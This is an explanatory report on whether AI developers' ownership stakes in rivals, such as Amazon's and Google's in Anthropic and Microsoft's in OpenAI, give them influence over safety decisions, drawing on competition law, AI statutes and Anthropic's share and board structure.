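# Whether an AI developer's stakes in other developers give it influence over their safety practice

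## Which AI developers own parts of others, and what influence over safety would mean

An AI developer is a company that trains its own AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI also train models. These companies compete, but several own parts of others. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon recently bought a stake in OpenAI too.

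AI developers have sold shares to bigger technology companies mostly because they need money, and those companies have cash as well as data centres. Between January and September 2026 Anthropic took in $33.2 billion and spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure, but still made an operating loss, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power, sell its models and compete directly with it, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Microsoft has moved towards a similar position with OpenAI, unveiling seven models of its own in 2026, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

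This report is about whether owning part of a rival gives an AI developer any say in how that rival handles the dangers of its models. The holder is the developer that owns the stake, and the investee is the developer that is partly owned. A stake can consist of shares or of debt that the holder can convert into shares. Influence means the ability to change the investee's decisions, whether or not the holder has ever used that ability.

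### What an investor can hold

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's value. It may carry one vote, many or none on the matters a company puts to its shareholders, most importantly who sits on the board. A board seat makes a person a director, with a vote on the board, which oversees the company and can usually dismiss its chief executive. A board observer may attend board meetings but not vote. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can turn into shares on agreed terms. A consultation right is a contractual right to be heard by management on major business matters.

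An investor can have an enormous financial interest in a developer but, on paper, hardly any say in it, as Amazon does with Anthropic. Amazon's shares carry no votes, and it has neither a board seat nor an observer there, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Amazon also holds convertible notes. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) explains that these turn into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year of the loan. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83. At that share price, $1,000 of lending converted at the higher price turns into 198 shares worth about $16,400.

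### Who holds what

As of early December 2026, these are the main stakes on public record. (The Google holdings belong strictly to its parent company, Alphabet.)

| Holder | Investee | Size of stake | Date of figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7%, without votes; 23.8% if Amazon converted all its notes | November 2026 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.7%, without votes | November 2026 |
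| Microsoft | OpenAI | Roughly 27%; lower since | October 2025 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Below 5%; includes $1 billion of shares bought at the listing | November 2026 |
| Amazon | OpenAI | About 5%, for $50 billion | July 2026 |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | Percentage not public; $30 billion investment | February 2026 |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Below 5%; includes $10 billion of shares bought at the listing | November 2026 |
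| Nvidia | Thinking Machines, Reflection | Not public | November 2026 |
| Google | SpaceX, which owns xAI | 551.2 million shares, less than 6% | June 2026 |

The percentages for Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic come from a filing of 17 November, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* repeated them on the first day of trading. They are probably a fraction of a point too high, because Anthropic enlarged the sale after the filing. The 23.8% figure also comes from the filing, as Asianet Newsable reported.

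A percentage also depends on what one divides by. At $83 a share Anthropic was worth roughly $1.1 trillion counting the shares that existed, and about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which means counting shares that options and similar promises could still create. Amazon's present shares are 14.7% of the smaller total and between 10% and 11% of the larger one. This may clear up an oddity in the coverage. Both NDTV Profit and Infobae give a contractual ceiling of 12% on Amazon's ownership, which 14.7% plainly exceeds, and neither explains how. Perhaps the contract counts against the larger total. (Google's ceiling is 14.99%.)

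Of the large stakes, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is the least certain in size. The 27% figure dates from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it was raising $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion, and Microsoft did not take part, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft skipped OpenAI’s 110B raise and says 'we’re still good'*. Issuing new shares reduces the percentage held by shareholders who buy none, so if the $730 billion excluded the new money, that round alone would have taken Microsoft from 27% to about 23.5%. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, which covers the quarter to September 2026, describes the stake as still shrinking. A fair guess is that it is now in the low twenties, in percent.

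Microsoft also committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, and Nvidia committed $10 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). Both then bought shares in the private sale that accompanied the listing. Anthropic's prospectus does not individually name investors with less than 5% unless they were selling shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. The only large shareholders it discloses are Amazon and Alphabet, so Microsoft and Nvidia each hold less than 5%.

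Amazon first invested $15 billion in OpenAI and promised $35 billion more once certain conditions were met. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) summarises press reports that those conditions could include a stock market listing or the achievement of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs at a human level across all kinds of tasks. By the end of July Amazon had paid the whole sum, although OpenAI had not listed. The estimate that Amazon owns about 5% of OpenAI comes from unnamed sources of the Financial Times, as relayed by the Taiwanese report 聯合新聞網's *亞馬遜500億美元投資OpenAI全數到位 取得約5%持股*; Amazon would not comment on the size of its holding. The conditions matter for safety even though they were dropped, because a payment that falls due when a company reaches a technical milestone gives the company a reason to hurry, even if the investor has no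 votes.

Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, but the table includes it because it has invested in so many developers. On 17 November it valued its stakes in private companies at $65.5 billion, almost three times the January figure, according to Infobae's *Nvidia casi triplicó desde enero el valor de sus inversiones* (2026). UA.News' *Nvidia's private-company stakes rise to $65.5 billion* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and two younger developers, Thinking Machines and Reflection, among the companies Nvidia has backed. The total does not show how much of each developer Nvidia owns.

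Google owns part of xAI indirectly, through the rocket company SpaceX. Google put about $900 million into SpaceX in 2015, and SpaceX bought xAI in 2026. The share count in the table is from a Reuters analysis in Outlook Business' *Alphabet's 2015 SpaceX Bet Now Worth $94 Bn, Tops Institutional Holders List*. Asianet Newsable's *Two Mag-7 Giants Hold Stakes In SPCX As Alphabet Discloses $94B Position* put the stake at about 6%, which is too high because it divides the value of the shares at the end of June, when the price peaked, by SpaceX's market value at a later, lower price. Google also pays SpaceX about $920 million a month for computing power, whereas in the Anthropic deals the investors supply computing power to the company they invested in.

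Individuals also hold stakes. Semafor has noted a report that Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, was an early investor in Anthropic. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, are also investors in Anthropic. A personal holding gives the investor's employer no rights, but it could affect the investor's motives, since someone who helps decide how fast one laboratory moves would profit from another's success.

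Some investment funds also back several rivals. Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and MGX of Abu Dhabi, which had already backed OpenAI and xAI, was negotiating to add Anthropic, according to Los Angeles Times' *Venture capitalists break decades-old taboo by backing AI competitors*. The main worry is that information will leak between rivals, which Michael Torosian, a partner at the law firm Baker Botts, called "the real risk". Some funds assign each investment to a different partner and restrict information sharing between those partners. Small investors often learn little anyway, because developers may limit what they share. OpenAI, for example, gives certain financial data only to investors above a certain size. The leak most relevant to safety would be a release date, because a developer that learned of a rival's imminent launch might cut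 its own testing short. The article gives no instance of this.

### The decisions an investor might affect

None of these holdings, as a number, reveals anything about safety. For that one has to ask about particular decisions. "Safety practice" covers at least these:

- Tests before release. Developers probe a new model for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or hacking, and for a tendency to deceive its users or evade control. An investor might affect how long the tests run, or whether outsiders get to run some of them.
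- Release dates. A holder that sells the investee's model to its own customers has an obvious interest in when the model arrives.
- Capability thresholds. Some developers set out in advance how capable a model has to be before it needs stronger safeguards. Influence could shift the threshold itself, or the judgement that a given model has crossed it.
- Security of model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. If the investee runs its models in the holder's data centres, the holder is already part of the security arrangements.
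- Computing power for safety research. Chips that run safety experiments are not earning revenue at the time.
- Incident disclosure, which means whether and how soon a developer tells the authorities or the public that a model has caused harm or slipped its restrictions.
- Pausing: halting the training of a model, or withdrawing one from sale. This is likely to be the most expensive decision on the list for anyone who owns shares.

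Some of these decisions, such as setting a launch date or dividing a computing budget, are also commercial policy. So if a competition authority found that a holder could influence an investee's commercial policy, that would be decent evidence that the holder could influence release dates and the computing power given to safety research. It would be much weaker evidence of influence over thresholds or incident disclosure, which a company may leave to different people working under different rules.

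The decisions also differ in how much an outsider can see. A model's release is public, but hardly anyone outside the company would notice if the tests took three weeks when the safety team had asked for nine.

### Four claims that people run together

Suppose Alder, a large AI developer, owns 15% of a smaller one, Birch. Birch plans to release a model on 1 March. In February, its safety team asks for a six-week delay because it has not finished testing whether the model can break into computer systems. What might it mean here for Alder to have influence over Birch?

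Influence might mean that Alder has a formal right, such as a clause in the investment contract that obliges Birch to consult Alder before it moves the date of any major release. This is the easiest claim to establish, because anyone with a copy of the contract can check it. But it shows little about whether Alder affects Birch's decisions, since Birch can consult Alder and then take its six weeks anyway.

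Saying that Alder has influence might mean that it could change Birch's decision. Suppose there is no such clause, but Birch runs everything on Alder's computers and could not move elsewhere before the summer. If Alder's chief executive objected to the delay, Birch would cut it from six weeks to two. The chief executive is busy and never objects, so Birch takes the full six weeks. Alder still has influence in this sense, because an objection would have shortened the delay.

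Influence might also mean that Alder has used its ability. In that case, Alder's chief executive telephones Birch, and Birch releases the model on 1 March with the tests unfinished. A record of the call is good evidence but not quite enough, because Birch wanted the revenue too and might have overruled its safety team without any prompting. Showing that Alder changed the decision also requires some reason to think that Birch would otherwise have waited.

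The last possibility is that Birch acts on what it thinks Alder wants without being asked. Birch's managers know that Alder has planned a sales event around 1 March, so they refuse the safety team's request for a six-week delay before it reaches the board. Alder can truthfully say that it never asked for anything, and a search of its emails would support that. The managers are acting on a belief about Alder that may be wrong, since Alder might not have minded the delay.

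These kinds of influence are easy to confuse. "Alder has no vote" describes formal rights, and "Alder has never asked us to change a release date" describes use. Both can be true of a company whose managers plan every launch around their biggest investor. Critics can make the opposite mistake and treat a large stake or computing contract as proof that the holder has interfered, when at most it is evidence that the holder could.

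## Choosing a test: what competition law and AI law count as influence

No law defines influence over an AI developer's safety practice. Merger law comes closest, because competition authorities have spent decades deciding when an investor who owns less than half of a company can still steer it. Most of these authorities can review a deal only if the buyer gains a certain degree of control. The degree required varies by jurisdiction, so a stake can qualify for review in the UK but not in the EU.

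### The United Kingdom's three levels

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, recognises three levels of control. A controlling interest generally means more than half of the votes. De facto control means the ability to determine a company's policy in practice without a majority of votes. Material influence, the lowest level, means the ability to materially influence that policy. Many other countries set a higher minimum, "decisive influence", according to the law firm Willkie's briefing *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026).

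Under the CMA's December 2025 guidance, the ability to influence a company is enough for material influence. The CMA need not show that the investor has ever used that ability, or that it could interfere in the company's daily running. If a company becomes less willing to pursue a strategy because it expects a conflict with an investor, that can also count towards a finding of influence. In the example of Alder and Birch, the CMA could therefore take account of Birch's guesses about what Alder wants.

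Votes are the easiest source of influence to measure. A shareholder with more than 25% of the votes in a UK company can generally block special resolutions, which need a three-quarters majority and are often required for large decisions, such as raising money for a new venture. Below 25%, the CMA normally wants other evidence as well, and it has only rarely found material influence below 15%. The CMA or its predecessors found material influence in two cases between those thresholds, when the broadcaster Sky bought 17.9% of its rival ITV and when Amazon bought about 16% of the delivery company Deliveroo (Willkie, *The revolution will be consulted upon beforehand*, 2025).

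These percentages do not apply well to the big American developers. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, and Delaware law lets a simple majority make most shareholder decisions. A quarter of the votes would block little unless the company's charter required a larger majority. In any case, Amazon and Google have no votes in Anthropic.

The CMA thinks a single director or observer on the board is unlikely to confer material influence unless the investor also has a sizeable shareholding or some contractual hold over the company. The ordinary protections of a minority shareholder, such as access to certain information, are unlikely to be enough either.

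For AI developers, the agreements probably matter most. The CMA may find material influence where a lender could threaten to withdraw its loans, or a supplier could threaten to stop supplying something the company cannot readily buy elsewhere, unless the company followed a particular policy. Dependence counts only if it gives the investor a way to influence strategic decisions. The investor does not need to own any shares, as Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* explains.

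The results of such a flexible test are hard to predict. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* criticised the CMA's idea of dependence as vague enough to cast suspicion on almost any investment by a large technology company in an AI developer. The law firm Clifford Chance asked the CMA to explain when convertible notes and non-voting shares, which Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic, count as giving influence. The revised guidance offers an example more than a rule, citing Microsoft as an investor that had a high degree of influence over OpenAI without any voting rights.

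In January 2026 the British government proposed a closed list of factors. Mondaq's *UK Antitrust Regime Set For Further Reform As Government Pushes Growth Agenda* lists them as shareholdings (for example, of at least 15%), board seats, vetoes over strategy, commercial agreements and access to confidential strategic information. By November the government appeared to have shelved the bill, according to Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026), so the open-ended test remains. The factor covering confidential information is still worth adopting because release dates could leak between rivals.

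There is no clear line between material influence and de facto control. The CMA's guidance gives the example of an investor whose expertise leads a company to follow its advice more than the investor's shareholding would seem to warrant. This could happen in safety if a small developer relied on a large investor's researchers for advice on how to test a dangerous model.

### Germany and the European Union

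Germany's threshold is also low. Its competition act covers purchases of 25% or 50% of a company, as well as any other link that gives the buyer a "competitively significant influence". In 2008 the German authority, the Bundeskartellamt, used this last category to prohibit the Austrian group A-TEC from acquiring 13.75% of the copper producer Norddeutsche Affinerie. German practice has generally required the influence to come through a position in the company, such as votes or board rights, so a computing contract alone would be a weaker basis for finding influence there than in the UK.

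The EU's test is stricter. The European Commission reviews a deal only if the buyer could exercise "decisive influence" over the company as a result. A minority shareholder can have decisive influence, for instance if it can veto the budget, the business plan or the appointment of senior managers. But an investor does not have it if the company takes its objections very seriously and can still overrule them.

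Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI shows how much the choice of test matters, because three competition authorities let it stand even though two of them thought Microsoft had influence. The Bundeskartellamt announced in November 2023 that the partnership did not need its approval. It thought Microsoft had gained competitively significant influence in 2019, but OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany at the time. EU regulators saw no need for a formal investigation because the partnership fell short of a takeover, according to Fortune (2024). In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA found a high degree of material influence but not de facto control.

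The Commission also normally reviews a deal only if at least two of the companies involved each have EU turnover above €250 million (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*). Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models that Nvidia has agreed to buy for $12.93 billion, has annual revenue of only $150 million. If an outright purchase of that size can fall below the threshold, the lack of a Commission review is very weak evidence that a minority stake is harmless.

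### The United States

In American law, Section 7 of the Clayton Act, a competition statute of 1914, prohibits buying a stake of any size in another company if this may substantially lessen competition. It does not sort stakes by level of control. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that the chemicals company du Pont had broken this rule with its 23% stake in General Motors, because the stake had helped it win the carmaker's orders for paint and fabrics. A cloud company that owns part of a customer is in a similar position.

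The section exempts anyone who buys shares solely for investment and does not use them "by voting or otherwise" to lessen competition. The exemption depends on the investor's purpose and conduct, so an investor can keep it even if it could influence the company.

Section 8 of the same act prohibits one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies above a certain size. The government does not have to prove any harm. This blocks the most obvious channel of influence between rival developers, but the section does not mention board observers or restrict phone calls between chief executives.

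Buyers must notify the US authorities before making larger share purchases. An investor is exempt if it ends up with no more than 10% of the voting shares and buys them solely for investment, which the rules define as not intending to take part in the company's basic business decisions. When the Federal Trade Commission introduced this definition in 1978, it listed being a competitor among the facts that could count against a buyer's claim to meet it, so a rival AI developer would struggle to use the exemption. Amazon and Google do not need the exemption for their Anthropic holdings, because the duty to notify does not cover non-voting shares or notes that convert into them. The lack of a US filing is therefore not evidence that a stake is passive. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update*, a federal court struck down an expanded filing form in February 2026.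 The older, less demanding form is back in use, so the authorities now get less information from buyers who do file.

In one American case, the government tried to make a developer sell its stakes in others. A federal court found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. That November, the Justice Department proposed, among other remedies, that Google sell its holdings in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing Google as an investor would harm it. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, saying a forced sale could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry, and instead asked for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

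The court's order does not affect Google's existing stakes. It bars Google from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser and its Gemini assistant, and requires it to share some search data with rivals. A judge refused in May 2026 to suspend part of the order, and both sides' appeals are pending, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The court never had to decide whether Google had any influence over Anthropic. The department was concerned that Google might use its AI investments to protect its position in search.

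### How authorities decided five AI cases

| Case | Authority and date | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft/OpenAI | Bundeskartellamt, November 2023 | Competitively significant influence | Influence since 2019, but too little business in Germany for a review |
| Microsoft/OpenAI | European Commission, 2024 | Decisive influence | Short of a takeover; no formal investigation |
| Microsoft/OpenAI | CMA, 5 March 2025 | Rise from material influence to de facto control | Material influence since 2019; no de facto control |
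| Google/Anthropic | CMA, 19 November 2024 | Material influence | None found |
| Amazon/Anthropic | CMA, 27 September 2024 | UK turnover and share of supply | Neither threshold met; no conclusion on influence |
| Microsoft/Mistral | CMA, 17 May 2024 | Material influence | None found |
| Microsoft/Inflection | CMA, 4 September 2024 | Whether Microsoft had acquired a business | It had; CMA cleared the deal |

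The CMA did not decide whether Amazon has influence over Anthropic, though its Amazon decision is the easiest to misread as a finding that Amazon has none. The CMA can review a deal only if the target's UK turnover is large enough or the two companies together have a large enough share of some market. *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million then required, and that the companies did not jointly supply 25% of any product or service in the UK. The CMA therefore ended its review, though it had noted that Amazon's right to be consulted on significant business issues could in principle contribute to material influence.

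The turnover threshold has since risen to £100 million, but Anthropic has grown much faster and would very probably pass the test now. The threshold is roughly $130 million, or 0.4% of the $33.2 billion Anthropic took in between January and September 2026. If Amazon gained new rights, the CMA could have to answer the question it avoided in 2024.

The CMA was too late to review Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, made in 2019. It normally has four months after a deal becomes public to send it for an in-depth investigation, and it had chosen not to examine this one at the time, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. It could therefore review only a later increase in control, and it found none. Microsoft acknowledged during the investigation that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019, so the missed deadline does not cast doubt on the influence itself. But because of that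 deadline, the CMA never had to decide what harm, if any, the influence did.

Only two of these cases contain a finding that a holder lacked material influence. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) was a fairly easy case because Microsoft had invested €15 million in the French developer, which would have become a stake of less than 1%, and supplied a modest part of its computing power. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) is more informative because Google was a major investor and supplier, and the CMA read the companies' internal documents as well as their contracts. But it describes the partnership as it stood two years before Anthropic's listing.

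Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and licensed its technology. Linklaters' *Twenty fourth Platypus Post the rise of intelligent partnerships* reports that the CMA decided this amounted to acquiring a business, which gave it jurisdiction. The decision did not depend on a minority stake, and a developer can likewise absorb a rival's safety team without buying any shares.

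### Does commercial policy include safety?

All of these tests were made for competition law. The CMA's test for material influence covers policy "relevant to the behaviour of the target entity in the marketplace". In the Google and Anthropic case, the CMA did not examine whether Google could affect the threshold at which Anthropic judges a model dangerous, or how quickly Anthropic reports an incident. Its conclusion of "no material influence" is therefore not a finding about safety decisions.

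There is also a good argument that safety decisions can count as commercial policy, since they can involve launch dates and computing budgets, which are commercial matters. The CMA's guidance counts a company's budget, business plan, strategic direction, major investments and choice of senior managers as commercial policy. OpenAI seems to have seen safety spending as a commercial matter too. When it first argued that Microsoft had no influence over it, it told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide resources among research and training, safety work and commercial products. The CMA recorded the statement without ruling on the safety part.

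Litigation in the United States suggests the same. In September 2026 a group of subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous but contend that such an agreement unlawfully restricts competition, according to Legal 500. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption from competition law that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Their request suggests that the pace of development is not purely a safety matter. US enforcers have not decided whether safety collaborations are a problem, and a senior official said in September that they needed to hear more first, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

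The argument is right about release dates and budgets, but it works better for findings of influence than for findings of no influence, because influence counts only if it is material to the company's commercial policy as a whole. Suppose an investor could only talk Birch out of a six-week delay for testing. The delay might barely affect Birch's strategy or its revenue for the year, so a competition authority could reasonably ignore it, even though it might be Birch's most important safety decision of the year.

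### What AI laws require about owners

One might expect the laws written for AI safety to fill this gap. Mostly they do not.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, fall on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. The framework must describe the developer's internal governance, but the developer does not have to name its shareholders or disclose their rights.

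A minority holder would almost certainly not be an affiliate. SB 53 does not define control, but California's corporations code generally treats it as the power to direct a company's management and policies, which is closer to the CMA's de facto control than to material influence. Amazon has no votes in Anthropic and, on the public record, falls well short of that power. Even Microsoft would probably not have it over OpenAI, because the CMA looked for the power to determine OpenAI's commercial policy and did not find it.

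This makes no practical difference for Anthropic and OpenAI, since each has far more than $500 million in revenue of its own. It could matter for a start-up that trains a model above the computing threshold, has revenue of $50 million and is 20% owned by Google. Google would not be an affiliate, so the start-up would have only the lighter duties, however much it depended on Google's data centres. If Google were an affiliate, its revenue would count and the start-up would have to publish a risk framework.

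New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments in 2026, largely follows California's law. It appears to go further on ownership by requiring large developers to file a statement identifying their bigger shareholders with a state office. That would be useful information about privately held developers, whose shareholder lists are seldom public. But a list of names and percentages does not show what an investor can veto or when management has to consult that investor.

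The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider", the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Owning shares in a provider does not by itself give an investor duties under the act. Ownership does affect whether a company counts as small enough for lighter treatment, because the EU's general definition of a small business usually adds part of the size of a shareholder with 25% or more to the company's own. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act, has a chapter on safety and security that uses "ownership" to mean managers' responsibility for risks. Signatories must say which managers are responsible for which risks and give them adequate resources, but the chapter does not require signatories to disclose whether an investor could get those resources cut.

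An assessor therefore has to adapt a test. Material influence is the best starting point because it depends on the ability to influence, covers contracts as well as votes, and has a threshold low enough to catch an investor like Microsoft, which the EU's test missed. It need not be limited to commercial policy. The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review a deal that enables the buyer to materially influence a company's policy, in order to protect national security rather than competition.

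To apply the test to safety, the assessor can replace commercial policy with each safety decision in turn and judge each one separately, since a single verdict on "influence over safety" would hide any differences between them. Alder might have material influence over Birch's release dates, because Birch depends on Alder's computers and Alder sells Birch's models. It might have none over the judgement of whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, if Birch leaves that judgement to a committee that Alder cannot appoint, pay or overrule.

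## Reading the rights that come with a stake

The rights that come with a stake are set out in several documents. A Delaware company's certificate of incorporation, which it files with the state, creates the classes of shares and sets their voting rights. If the company sells shares to the public, its prospectus describes those classes and names the largest holders. Investment agreements and loan notes cover board seats, vetoes and conversion terms. A side letter, which is a separate agreement, gives one investor rights that the main documents do not show. Anyone can obtain the certificate and the prospectus, but companies usually keep the agreements private.

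Shareholders rarely vote directly on safety decisions. They elect directors, the directors choose the chief executive and approve the budget, and the chief executive's staff decide how long to test a model. A right to vote at the annual meeting therefore affects safety slowly, through who runs the company. A right to talk to management carries much less formal power, but it could affect a release planned for next month.

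### Anthropic's share classes and votes

Anthropic has five classes of shares. Libnanews' *Anthropic* describes four of them, based on the final prospectus of 18 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* explains the fifth, Class E, based on the version filed in October.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on the company's value | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share |
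| N | Amazon, Google and other strategic investors | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F | Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the total on general matters, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes the directors who fill a majority of board seats |
| E | Employees, roughly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity | No | Special matters only |

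The Class F share's voting weight adjusts at every vote to stay at 50.1%, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority usually decides, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot direct it alone. If the founders don't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's shares according to the final prospectus, as reported in Financer.com's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The amendment filed a day earlier had put it at 14.7%. If these shares had ordinary votes, Class F would still have 50.1% of the vote, and all the other shares would divide the remaining 49.9%. Amazon would get 14.6% of that 49.9%, or about 7.3% of the total vote. Google, with 13.7% of the shares, would get 6.8%. If Amazon also converted all its notes, it would own 23.8% of the shares and have 11.9%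 of the vote.

Each of these figures is below 15%, the level under which the CMA has rarely found material influence. Even if Amazon, Google and every other shareholder voted together, a united Founder LLC would outvote them. Amazon's lack of votes therefore matters less than it might seem, because the founders' share would have stopped it from winning an ordinary vote anyway.

The founders' control comes mostly from extra votes rather than from how much they own. Before the listing, the seven founders together held about 1.7 billion Class A shares, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), and they sold a few in the offering. They now own just under 13% of Anthropic, less than either Amazon or Google owns. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that without extra votes the founders would have had a limited voice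 once public shareholders arrived. The extra votes and their Class A shares together give them roughly 60% of the vote.

Shareholders with ordinary votes elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, and they decide on mergers and most changes to the certificate. These votes matter because a merger could put every safety decision under new management, but they affect release dates or testing only through the people who end up in charge.

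One way Class N shares could still gain votes is through a sale. Infobae reports that a Class N share becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole holding to one buyer, that buyer would have about a fifth of Class A and a tenth of the total vote. Amazon must first wait out a restriction on selling that lasts between six months and a year.

The other way is to buy Class A shares on the stock exchange. Owning Class N shares does not by itself prevent this, so an assessor should look for a "standstill", which is a promise not to buy voting shares. Based on the share counts in the prospectus, there are about 7.6 billion Class A shares. At the listing price of $83, Amazon would have to pay about $6.3 billion for each 0.5% of the vote.

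The founders' control could also end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment, according to Libnanews. Class A holders would then decide general matters by themselves. Amazon and Google would still have no votes, but a buyer of Amazon's shares would have a fifth of the votes instead of a tenth.

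### Votes that the law requires

Class N shares have no vote "except where required by law", a standard phrase that is easy to skip. Delaware's corporation statute does require some votes. Under Section 242(b)(2), the holders of a class vote separately on a change to the certificate if it would do any of the following:

- change the number of shares that the company may issue in that class (a company can opt out of this vote in its certificate, and many do);
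- change the par value of those shares, a nominal amount with little practical importance;
- alter the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of the class for the worse.

Such a change needs a majority of the class. Amazon holds 33.9% of Class N and Google 31.6%, so with 65.5% between them they could approve or block it together, but neither could alone. If Amazon converted all its notes, it would receive about 1.56 billion more Class N shares and own roughly 48% of the class. It would then need the votes of only about another 2% to reach a majority.

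The two companies could do very little about safety with this vote, because the Delaware Supreme Court has read the provision narrowly. In January 2024 it decided a case about Fox and Snap, which had both changed their certificates to shield their officers from some lawsuits. Holders of the companies' non-voting shares argued that they should have had a separate vote. The court disagreed because the ability to sue officers was not a special feature of the non-voting class.

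Most changes to Anthropic's safety governance would fail the same test. Abolishing the trust, or deleting the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly, would not change the terms of the Class N shares. The founders would need other consents for either change, but Amazon and Google would probably have no separate vote with which to block or support it. They would probably have no vote on a merger either, because Delaware law entitles non-voting shareholders to notice of a merger vote but does not let them take part.

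The class vote could matter indirectly, through funding. If Anthropic wanted to issue more Class N shares than its certificate allows, and had not opted out of the vote on share numbers, Amazon and Google could block the increase. That would cut off one source of the cash a company needs to keep operating after it pauses a model. But Anthropic could still sell Class A shares, so the threat would be fairly weak.

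Delaware law also gives shareholders some rights that do not depend on votes. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. At a listed company, anyone who owns $2 million of shares can sue to enforce this duty. Amazon could therefore sue if the board withdrew a profitable model, claiming that the directors had ignored the shareholders, or if the board released a dangerous one. I doubt either suit would succeed, since the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it.

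Shareholders with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement, can also inspect board minutes and the papers behind board decisions. For safety, this right is most relevant to incidents, because Amazon could use it to learn what Anthropic's directors knew about one. The inspection would usually come too late to change how Anthropic handled the incident.

### The board and the trust

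A board seat gives an investor much more influence over safety decisions than a share does. Directors can cut a research budget or refuse to let a model go on sale. They may also control capability thresholds. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets such thresholds, required the board to approve any changes to the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A board observer would hear the discussion of such a change, and any doubts about a model due for release.

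Amazon has no such seat at Anthropic, and Google had no right to appoint a director when the CMA examined its stake in 2024. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trustees could at first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They are also entitled to advance notice of certain major actions by the board.

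The trust does not run the company or set its strategy. If Amazon persuaded Anthropic's management to shorten a test, the trustees might never hear of it. If they did, their remedy would be to replace directors. The trust therefore protects the company much less against an investor who can influence the chief executive than against one who wants to take over the board.

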